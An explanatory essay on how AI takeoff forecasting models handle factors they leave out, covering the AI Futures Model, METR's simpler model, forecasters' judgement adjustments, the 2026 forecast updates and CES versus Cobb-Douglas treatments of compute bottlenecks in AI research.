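# Outside-context problems in AI takeoff models: when a new prior or parameter is enough, and when the model must change

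## What is an outside-context problem for a takeoff model?

Takeoff means the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from automating AI research to far exceeding humans, and the speed at which it does so. A takeoff model uses equations to describe how computing power, human researchers and AI labour together produce better AI, which then adds to the AI labour. Modellers run the equations many times with different numbers to get a range of dates. Every such model leaves things out. Most omissions are harmless, but a few could make the forecast badly wrong, and the worst of these are called outside-context problems, a phrase from science fiction.

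Iain M. Banks introduced the outside-context problem in his novel *Excession* (1996). The narrator says that most civilizations meet only one, and that it tends to destroy them. His example is a tribe on a big, fertile island. The tribe farms the land, has the wheel or writing, is at peace with its neighbours, and has labour to spare for building temples. Then an iron steamship arrives, and armed strangers tell the islanders that they now belong to an emperor, owe him taxes and must listen to his priests.

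Suppose the islanders had kept careful forecasts of their harvests and of raids by their neighbours. A bad harvest would have been an error within such a forecast. The steamship is a different kind of failure, because no quantity in the forecast could have taken a value that meant "steamship". The landing was routine for the emperor's admiral, so whether an event is outside the context depends on whose context it is. Banks also compared the idea with the computer game *Civilization*, where a battleship can turn up while the player still has wooden sailing ships. That case is milder, because anyone who has read the manual knows that the game contains battleships and is surprised only by the timing.

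The same distinction applies to takeoff models. In the loose sense, an outside-context problem for a takeoff model is any factor the model has no variable for, while in the strict sense it is a factor the model's makers had not conceived of. The loose sense covers at least three grades of omission.

Modellers leave out some factors they know about. Thomas Kwa's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets out a deliberately small model and lists its omissions. Kwa works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. One factor he omits is feedback from the wider economy into AI progress. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, includes that feedback, so the same factor can be outside one model and inside another.

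The modellers know about other factors but cannot put a number on them. Eli Lifland, who builds models at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of training data. The group's model treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. Data could be a bigger or smaller bottleneck than that assumes, and he guesses that modelling it would lengthen the forecast a bit. His colleague Brendan Halstead worries about the trustworthiness of AI systems. Their unreliability already holds down uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work, so a trend in uplift partly reflects it. But if trustworthiness improves more slowly than technical skill, the trend may slow down later. He can give the direction of this effect but not its size. This grade overlaps with the previous one, since modellers often leave a factor out because it is hard to measure.

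Another grade consists of factors that nobody has conceived of. No current example is possible, because naming a factor moves it into one of the other grades. Lifland keeps an entry for unknown limitations and mistakes, which allows for such factors without identifying any. Examples come only with hindsight, and even those tend to be weak. The model that the group used in April 2025 to forecast the automation of coding ignored diminishing returns to software research (the same effort yields less progress as the easy discoveries run out). Its makers had not realised that they were assuming this away. But the factor was already known in the field. Tom Davidson's earlier takeoff model had a term for it, as Lifland acknowledged in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026. A war, a moratorium or a new way of training AI is also outside the models, but forecasters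 already talk about such things, so they are not outside-context problems.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, published by the AI Futures Project at the end of December 2025, is a good example because it is so detailed, with 33 parameters by METR's count. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train an AI of a given ability, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The model uses the same equations throughout, but its developers divide events into three stages because different processes dominate at different times.

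The first stage is the automation of coding. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The hard part is estimating how much effective compute full automation takes. The original version relied on the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR measures the time horizon of successive AI systems, and the modellers extrapolated the trend to a horizon that seemed long enough for full automation. By August 2026 they had added two other ways to estimate the effective compute needed, one based on uplift and one on AI companies' revenue.

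The stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a leading AI project's whole coding staff. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's April 2025 models used a more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder (SC). An SC must match a hypothetical workforce with thirty times as many human coders, each working thirty times as fast. Dates for AC and SC are therefore not directly comparable.

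The next step is automating research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. The modellers separate it from coding because the two have different limits. A company with unlimited coding labour still has a limited number of chips for experiments, and Lifland recalled on AXRP that infinite coding labour speeds up research in the model by something like fifteen times. Better taste makes every experiment more valuable, so a shortage of chips limits it less. When AI matches the best human researcher at both taste and coding, the model has reached the superhuman AI researcher milestone, and AI research no longer needs human researchers.

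In the third stage, AI improves itself. The first milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is much better than the best human at research. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) can match or beat the leading human specialists on nearly every cognitive task. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much better than the best humans at those tasks. The makers define "much better" as a gap between ASI and the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

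How fast this stage goes depends heavily on two numbers. Write S for software efficiency and R for research effort, which is the volume of experiments weighted by the taste that goes into them. In the model,

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Now hold chips and coding fixed, and let research taste grow with software efficiency as S^m. Research effort then grows as S^m too, and the proportional growth rate of software, (dS/dt)/S, varies as S^(m−β). If m is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If m is smaller, each doubling takes longer, and a fast takeoff needs help from more chips or more coding. The makers call the accelerating case a taste-only singularity, and with Lifland's parameters it occurred in 38% of the runs of December 2025. Physical limits on intelligence eventually halt the acceleration, though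 usually too late to affect the arrival of ASI much.

The equations model software research and take growth in the chip supply as given. They have no variable for AI that designs better chips, builds chip factories or automates the general economy. Lifland and Halstead both expect these effects to shorten the slower takeoffs, and both account for them outside the model.

### How the AI 2027 scenario relates to its models

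Many people met this work through *AI 2027*, a scenario that the group published in April 2025 with several numerical forecasts as supplements. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. Lifland told AXRP that only part of the story came directly from the models. The forecast of computing power came early and went more or less straight into the narrative, and a list of hypotheses about what an AI might want supplied the fictional AI's goals. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. They helped to space out the milestones, but they served mainly to explain the group's reasoning. Shifting the story by a year would have meant rewriting much of it, so the group kept the dates, even though the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for human-level AI to 2028 by the time of publication.

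The story also contains events for which the takeoff model had no variable. China steals OpenBrain's most advanced system, an insider leaks a memo about warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The model took an estimate of how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next and divided it by the speed-up from AI. Three years of human work at five times the speed, for example, takes three-fifths of a year. A theft or a vote affects the result only if someone decides that it should change the estimate or the speed-up.

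Scenarios tend to include too few surprises. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include it. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. He thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few such events.

### Structure, parameter and prior

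A far smaller model is enough to show what a forecaster can alter. Suppose that the best AI has a time horizon of one hour and that the horizon doubles every six months:

horizon after t months = 1 hour × 2^(t/d), with d = 6

It reaches 64 hours after six doublings, or three years. The structure is the variables and the equation that links them, which in this model includes the rule that every doubling takes equally long. The doubling time d is a parameter, a number in the equation. A prior is the probability distribution the forecaster assigns to d before seeing new evidence. If d could be four to eight months, the forecast changes from three years to a range of two to four years.

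New evidence may change only d. In their update for the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, after METR revised its measurements and new AI systems stayed on the fast trend.

If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the first six doublings take about 28 months rather than 36. The old equation gives the same date with a d of about 4.7 months, so a forecaster couldn't tell from that date alone which equation produced it. But with shrinking doubling times, infinitely many doublings fit into sixty months, after which the horizon is infinite, and the old equation can't produce that result with any value of d.

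A modeller who anticipates this can write the shrinkage into the equation as a second parameter, where a value of 1 means no shrinkage. The difference in structure then becomes a difference between two parameter values. The AI Futures Model has such a parameter, and METR objects that it alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. So a parameter can matter as much as any structural change, and whether a difference counts as one or the other depends partly on how the equation was written. The model must change only when no setting of it, as written, can produce the behaviour in question.

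METR acknowledges that its own small model fails that test for takeoff. The model has eight parameters and no separate variable for research taste. Human labour goes only to tasks that AI cannot yet do, and the automated share of AI research approaches 100% but never reaches it. Growth can be faster than exponential only if the inputs grow that fast. Kwa chose these assumptions to be conservative, and he presents the result, a median of late 2032 for 99% automation, as a forecast of when automation arrives. The model cannot predict the speed of what follows, whatever values its parameters take.

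A forecaster who finds that a factor has no variable can do five things about it.

1. Change a parameter, so that an existing number carries the factor's average effect, as a longer doubling time might stand in for a shortage of data.
2. Widen a prior, so that the runs cover more of the outcomes that the factor could bring about.
3. Adjust the output, which means leaving the model as it is and moving its final forecast by judgement, as Lifland does for data, to reach what forecasters call an all-things-considered view.
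4. State the forecast conditionally, as the AI Futures Project has done since August 2026 by forecasting only the case in which AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.
5. Build new structure, as the same group did when it began to simulate the leading AI's training run explicitly, partly so that it could estimate the effect of policies that restrict computing power.

A forecaster can use only some of these options for a factor that nobody has conceived of. Adding new structure means describing a mechanism, and a condition is of little use unless it specifies what it excludes. The forecaster can still widen or shift the estimates without knowing what is wrong with them, or reserve some probability for whatever is missing from the list.

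## How do takeoff forecasters correct for what their models leave out?

Lifland and Kokotajlo adjust the output of their AI Futures Model by judgement to allow for things the equations miss. In December 2025 each ran the model with his own parameters and published its results alongside his adjusted forecast, so readers can see how large the corrections were and roughly what they were for.

### The adjustments of December 2025

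Lifland made AC later and takeoff faster:

| Quantity | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for AC | late 2030 | mid 2032 |
| Date by which AC is 90% likely | 2062 | 2085 |
| Chance of AC to ASI within one year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of AC to ASI within three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's main reasons for the later dates were a possible shortage of data and undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had also allowed for unknown mistakes in April 2025, when the model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028 and his own was 2030. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed a separate estimate, also forecast a later date than the model. By December the rebuilt model gave a date of about 2032, and Lifland was glad he had added the time. The new date is limited evidence that he was right to do so, because it came from the same group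 and neither forecast could yet be checked against events.

Lifland said the new model needed a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes because the group had tested it more thoroughly. The total shift was still about a year and a half, similar to the April shift, though the new one also covered data. It was about a third of the remaining wait, compared with about two-fifths in April if 2030 means the middle of that year.

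His reasons for a faster takeoff were more specific. One was that the equations omit feedback from chipmaking and the wider economy. Another was that they omit changes in the kind of research companies do. A company with a vast supply of AI labour can get around its shortage of chips by turning to projects that need a lot of labour and few experiments. Lifland published a supplement listing all the adjustments he had considered.

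Kokotajlo was less sure which way to adjust his forecast. His intuition was that events would follow *AI 2027* a year or two late, which was earlier than the model suggested, but he thought this intuition was probably wrong. He also worried about how much the model relied on METR's time horizons. Replacing his accelerating trend with a plain exponential one, with everything else the same, delayed AC by five years, to 2034. With the four-month doubling time of recent AI systems, the exponential trend gave 2030.

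He added a year to everything, which put his median for AC at 2030 and for the superhuman AI researcher at 2031. He also widened both ends of the distribution, putting about 9% on things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and about 6% on there still being no artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost everything) in 2050. For takeoff, he followed Lifland and moved some probability from the slow end to the fast end.

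### Why the corrections point in opposite directions

Lifland thinks that unknown mistakes in the model would, on average, delay AC and slow takeoff. But he also knows of omissions that would speed takeoff up, and he judges their effect to be stronger, so it is consistent for him to correct the two forecasts in opposite directions.

It is reasonable to think that unknown mistakes make forecasts too early. A forecast of automation includes only the obstacles its makers thought of, and any they missed would add time. When the group rebuilt its April 2025 model, each of the large corrections moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder later. But this is evidence about one model, and a different model might leave out a shortcut instead.

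Uncertainty about speed also lengthens the slow case more than it shortens the fast one. Suppose the remaining work would take four years at the expected pace, but the true pace is equally likely to be half or double that. The wait is then either eight years or two, with an average of five. This asymmetry is a good reason to stretch the late end of a forecast, as Lifland did when he moved his 90% date by 23 years. It doesn't justify moving the median, because the wait is still as likely to be under four years as over. To move the median, a forecaster has to believe that the mistakes mostly lie in one direction.

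The main argument for a faster takeoff is the omitted feedback from AI into the chip supply. But factories take longer to build than software, so a takeoff of a few months would end before new factories mattered. Lifland's numbers fit this reasoning. He moved 17 percentage points of probability away from takeoffs longer than three years, 13 of them to takeoffs of one to three years and only 4 to takeoffs of under a year.

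Other known omissions could slow takeoff down. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from the superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI, which can match top experts at nearly everything. In the AI Futures Model, this step consists of more AI research, so faster research shortens it. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually reply that the step needs inputs from outside AI research, such as data that someone has to collect in other fields. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to argue the case. The model's makers describe its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

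If such data takes years to gather, it could cancel the speed-up that Lifland added for hardware. The direction of a correction depends on which known omissions forecasters count and how much weight they give each one, so Lifland and Tadepalli could agree on every equation for AI research and still move the date of superintelligence in opposite directions.

### The advantages and costs of adjusting the output

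The most obvious advantage of adjusting a forecast directly is speed. A forecaster can move a median in an afternoon, whereas the group needed months to implement and document the model changes it released in August 2026. An adjustment also doesn't need a mechanism, so it can allow for mistakes that nobody has found.

Judgement can also draw on knowledge that a forecaster cannot publish or quantify. In December Kokotajlo mentioned private information that pointed to somewhat shorter timelines. He planned to return to it in one to three months, when he would know more, and expected to move his dates earlier then. This plan is odd because if a forecaster expects new information to raise a probability on average, the probability is already too low. The forecaster should move part of the way at once, but Kokotajlo instead moved his dates a year later.

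The group defended the general practice in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which answers a detailed attack on the April 2025 model by a physicist who blogs as titotal. The group said that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely and that it used other evidence itself. That fairly answers the charge that it believed its own equations too readily, but critics can't examine the part of the forecast that rests on this other evidence. Titotal had declined to discuss the all-things-considered forecast because the group had explained only that it allowed for geopolitics and the wider economy. The group's explanations in December 2025 were much fuller.

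Forecasters rarely say what evidence would reverse an adjustment, even when they explain the adjustment well. A parameter such as the doubling time is based on a measurement and should change when the measurement does, but a year added for caution has no corresponding measurement. Kokotajlo said he would move towards shorter timelines if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and towards longer ones if it only doubled or did worse. He also wanted better data on uplift. But this evidence bears on his forecast as a whole, and he did not say which of it would make him remove the extra year.

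Adjusting the date of AC and the length of takeoff separately creates a further problem, because the two are linked in the model. Some parameters speed up research both before and after coding is automated. The model's makers measured this link by how quickly research would accelerate through better research taste alone. In 17% of all runs, each doubling of research speed took at most about 70% as long as the one before. The same was true of 35% of the runs that reached the superhuman coder in 2027.

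A simplified example shows the effect of losing that link. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AC arrives in 2028 and takeoff lasts one year, and in the other, AC arrives in 2034 and takeoff lasts five. Superintelligence then comes in either 2029 or 2039, so the chance of it by 2030 is 50%. Now suppose someone keeps the same even odds for the AC date and for the length of takeoff, but treats the two as independent. Superintelligence could then come in 2029, 2033, 2035 or 2039, all equally likely. The chance of it by 2030 drops to 25%, although neither of the separate forecasts has changed.

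A forecaster may have good reason to drop the link. Kokotajlo doubts that it holds, because if AC comes late, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. But if a forecaster publishes two adjusted distributions without stating how they are connected, readers have to guess, and the chance of superintelligence in the next few years depends heavily on that connection.

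Forecasters can leave each simulated run intact and change how much weight it gets. They give more weight to runs that fit new evidence, and less or none to runs that contradict it. The AI Futures Project reweighted its runs this way in November 2026, after seeing evidence that its model had treated as very unlikely.

### The updates of 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, in its first revision after December, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both starting dates are slightly earlier than the ones the two forecasters had given in December. Their medians for TED-AI moved earlier by about a year and a half.

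Part of the change came from the shorter doubling time, which is a parameter, but the group also listed evidence that its model had no variable for at the time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies whom the group respects were still predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. The group gave these predictions only a little weight, since many other researchers disagree. It reasoned that if nobody at these companies thought AC was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favour.

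The group had also compared events with its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid 2029. They then adjusted this projection because growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers would probably slow, which would slow progress further until automation began to help. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

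*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added uplift and revenue as anchors for the model in August, and the three forecasters' dates became only slightly earlier. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, gave a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

Less than three months later the group changed its forecast much more sharply. On 5 November METR released a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The researchers concluded that Anthropic's AI systems were improving about twice as fast as before, judging by scores on well-specified tests. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old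 pace, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The group responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They took METR's estimates to mean that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate, which would put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. A speed-up of this size is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research needs chips as well as labour. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

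The group then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Ignores further acceleration from automation |
| Extend the labour uplift that researchers report | mid 2028 | Ignores further acceleration; self-reports may be too high |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | late 2027 | Ignores further acceleration |
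| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI ability | July or December 2027 | Depends on when the speed-up began |
| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 | Assumes that software progress alone can sustain an intelligence explosion |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Relies on runs that the model had treated as very unlikely |

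The small models are a check on the large one. If the large model's structure is wrong in a way nobody has identified, a straight line through recent data may not share the error. But agreement among the six methods is weaker confirmation than six independent results would be, because most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic.

Filtering the runs keeps the link between the date of AC and the speed of takeoff, because every surviving run is a complete history. But the surviving runs are those whose combinations of parameter values the modelers had considered least plausible. The procedure also assumes that the old equations are right and only the parameter values were wrong. The result was also sensitive to one further observation. When the group added the requirement of a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, the date of AC moved later, because this removed many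 of the runs in which the speed-up had grown most steeply since the spring.

Lifland and colleagues said that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive at some point in 2027, rather than simply adopting the February date. They also gave chances of between 35% and 65% that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong, considering both different parameter values and changes to its structure, but came to no firm conclusion. Adjusting the output let them change their forecast before they knew what was wrong with the model. Waiting for a repaired model could have left in place a forecast they no longer believed.

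In the November forecast, Lifland moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. If the new date is right, the time he had added for unknown mistakes in April and again in December 2025 moved his forecasts in the wrong direction, as did Kokotajlo's extra year. The intuition that Kokotajlo had set aside would then have been the better guide. It is too early to tell, because the new dates are also forecasts.

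### Disputes over the November forecast

METR's figure is still open to question. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence from the published report because, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, it was proprietary and might help competitors. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mother Jones also reported that critics have questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on. At the low end of the range, with the same 80% share, AI's part of the speed-up would be only about 1.2 times, which would be much less surprising.

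Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but has since become less comfortable with that position. He now thinks more computing power for experiments probably accounts for some of the acceleration. If so, the share due to AI is smaller than METR guessed, and the acceleration will reinforce itself less.

Evidence from other companies points to slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI in real work. He found that at OpenAI, the length of research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would suggest. He attributes the difference to tests favouring tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messier. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not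 released enough detail, so he and METR were largely looking at different companies. They also measured different things, so test scores could be rising twice as fast as before while the work that AI can finish unaided grows much more slowly.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the forecasters should have updated earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he pointed out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for one of its models. He considered large updates in November a sign of earlier mistakes. Yet his own forecast was more cautious than the group's. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were starting to expect superintelligence that year.

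His complaint about timing shows the problem with making an adjustment without specifying what evidence would reverse it. If Kokotajlo had written in December 2025 how large a speed-up a leading company would have to report for him to remove his extra year, Anthropic's documentation might have been enough to prompt a revision in September, or at least an argument about whether a company's estimate of its own progress should count.

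## When can a changed parameter stand in for a missing factor?

A forecaster who wants to correct the model, rather than just add a year to its forecast, usually tries changing a parameter first, because that needs no new equations. A parameter change can stand in for a missing factor if some setting of the old model's parameters gives nearly the same predictions as a larger model that includes the factor. The predictions must nearly match under every condition the forecast will be used for, so fitting past data is not enough.

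In the small model, the time horizon doubles every six months. If a shortage of training data slows progress by a fifth from the start, a doubling time of 7.5 months reproduces this exactly at every later date, so the model needs no variable for data. But if the shortage begins only when the horizon reaches 64 hours, the doubling time changes from six months to 7.5 months at that point, and no single value is right for a forecast that covers both periods.

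The conditions that matter depend on the forecast. The arrival date of the Automated Coder may depend on what happens when research labour grows a few times over, while the speed of takeoff depends on what happens when it grows a thousandfold. The same parameter can be adequate for the first forecast and useless for the second. Forecasting the effect of a cap on chips also means considering levels of compute that no company has had to work with. A parameter that reflects how people behave now may also shift once they react to AI.

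A rough sketch of the larger model is often enough to show that no changed parameter can stand in for the missing factor. This makes the test useful even though a forecaster who already had the full model could simply use it.

### A bottleneck that no exponent can imitate

Suppose that AI researchers spend half the time behind each advance on thinking and coding, and half on running experiments. Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments, both measured relative to today. The time per advance is ½/L + ½/K, and the rate of research is one divided by that time:

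R = 1 / (½L⁻¹ + ½K⁻¹)

This is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function with equal shares and an exponent of −1. If compute stays at today's level, K is 1 and the formula simplifies to R = 2L/(L + 1). Doubling the labour raises the rate to 4/3, or about 1.33. Multiplying the labour by 1,000 raises the rate to 2,000/1,001, or about 2.0. No amount of labour can more than double the rate, because the experiments still take as long as before.

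A modeller who overlooks this bottleneck might choose the simpler Cobb-Douglas function, R = L^a × K^(1−a). With K at 1, only L^a is left, and the modeller can set the exponent a to match the gain from doubling the labour:

2^a = 4/3, so a = ln(4/3) / ln 2 ≈ 0.415

With a thousand times the labour, this function gives 1,000^0.415, or 17.6, which is almost nine times the correct figure. Fitting the exponent at L = 1,000 instead gives about 0.1, which is too low for small increases in labour.

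| Labour L | CES, exponent −1 | Cobb-Douglas fitted at L = 2 | Cobb-Douglas fitted at L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.60 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 6.76 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 17.6 | 2.00 |

The CES function and the first Cobb-Douglas function differ by at most about 1.5% between L = 1 and L = 2, so it would be hard to tell them apart using records from a company whose research labour had doubled.

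The mismatch arises because a Cobb-Douglas function has a fixed exponent, so 1% more labour always raises output by about a%. In the CES example, 1% more labour raises output by about 1/(L + 1)%, which falls from half a percent at today's level to about a thousandth of a percent at L = 1,000. A fixed exponent can match the average gain over a short range of L, but not the gains across the whole range.

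A changed exponent absorbs the bottleneck in a forecast that stops at twice today's labour, but not in a takeoff forecast. The AI Futures Model puts a ceiling on the benefit of coding labour in the same way, but a Cobb-Douglas function with a positive exponent has no ceiling.

### Enlarging the model until the dispute is about a number

The general CES function has a share s for labour and an exponent ρ:

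R = [s × L^ρ + (1−s) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Setting s to ½ and ρ to −1 gives the example above. The Cobb-Douglas function is also a member of this family, reached as ρ approaches zero. For small ρ, L^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln L, and K^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln K. The bracket is then close to 1 + ρ[s ln L + (1−s) ln K], and its logarithm is close to ρ[s ln L + (1−s) ln K]. Multiplying by 1/ρ leaves

ln R = s ln L + (1−s) ln K, which means R = L^s × K^(1−s).

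Statisticians say the smaller model is nested in the larger one. As with the shrinking doubling times, a dispute about structure becomes one about the value of a parameter, here ρ.

Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1, the function is Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to output. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. In the worked example, σ = ½.

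Enlarging the model makes the disagreement explicit but does not settle it. Suppose the only evidence is that doubling the labour multiplies the rate of research by 1.33. Every value of ρ from −1 to 1 can fit this evidence with a suitable share s. But with a thousand times the labour, ρ values of −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1 multiply the original rate by 2.0, 3.2, 17.6, 155 and 334. A forecaster with no further evidence has to choose a prior over ρ, and the takeoff forecast will mostly reflect that choice. The larger model is still an improvement, because a prior over the Cobb-Douglas exponent cannot include the ceiling.

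The larger family still keeps σ the same at every scale, so it cannot describe research in which labour can easily replace compute at first, while small experiments are still informative, but only with difficulty later. A modeller who suspects this pattern needs an even larger family, in which σ can vary with scale.

### How easily can labour replace compute in AI research?

Forecasters care about σ because AI could soon supply enormous amounts of research labour, while chips take longer to make. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a compute bottleneck one of the strongest objections to the idea that better algorithms alone could produce accelerating progress.

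Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher. A company that minimises its costs will follow

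ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant,

so the slope of the line is an estimate of σ. With raw compute as the input, the slope was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

The second version of the model assumes that researchers must test ideas at close to the scale of the largest AI systems. The relevant input is therefore the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute used to train its leading systems. As those systems grow, each experiment needs more compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

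| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All firms and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar across these checks, which is true only of the frontier-experiments column. In the other column, the different price calculation lowers the estimate of σ from well above 1 to slightly below it, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out 1.

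In Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition for explosive growth depends heavily on whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is above or below 1. The quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where F is research effort, a CES function of compute and labour. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. The conditions below assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ equals 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, λ counts only in proportion to labour's share. If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only when φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a high φ fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion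 without AI.

Both versions of the model are special cases of a function that divides research compute by training compute raised to a power ψ. Setting ψ = 0 gives raw compute, and ψ = 1 gives frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that if ψ is 0, adding training compute to a regression that already accounts for wages and prices should not change the estimate of σ. Adding it changes the estimate completely, which counts against the raw-compute version.

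The data are too weak to give Whitfill and Wu's result much weight. They had only 27 observations and no direct record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so once the regression accounts for training compute, only changes in headcount are left to explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed the same over the decade, because it would change only the regression's constant term. If the true ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong.

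If researchers can learn what they need from experiments at a thousandth of the full scale, they can run a thousand times as many. A constant advantage of this kind would not change the conditions for an explosion, but AI might get steadily better at drawing conclusions from small experiments. The bottleneck would then ease as AI improved, an effect that neither version of the model includes.

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues try to do without the full research function. They argue that the local elasticity, which is how much research effort rises when AI gets slightly better, is enough to tell whether AI progress is currently sustaining its own acceleration. A company could measure this elasticity without understanding why it has the value it does.

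Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1. They put the first, the return to research effort, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second, the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency, is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by more than about 1/6.5, or 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift after a gain of 16 points, which is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value is probably further below the threshold. They published this in September 2026, before METR's November study of Anthropic, and already thought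 the gain per point was rising.

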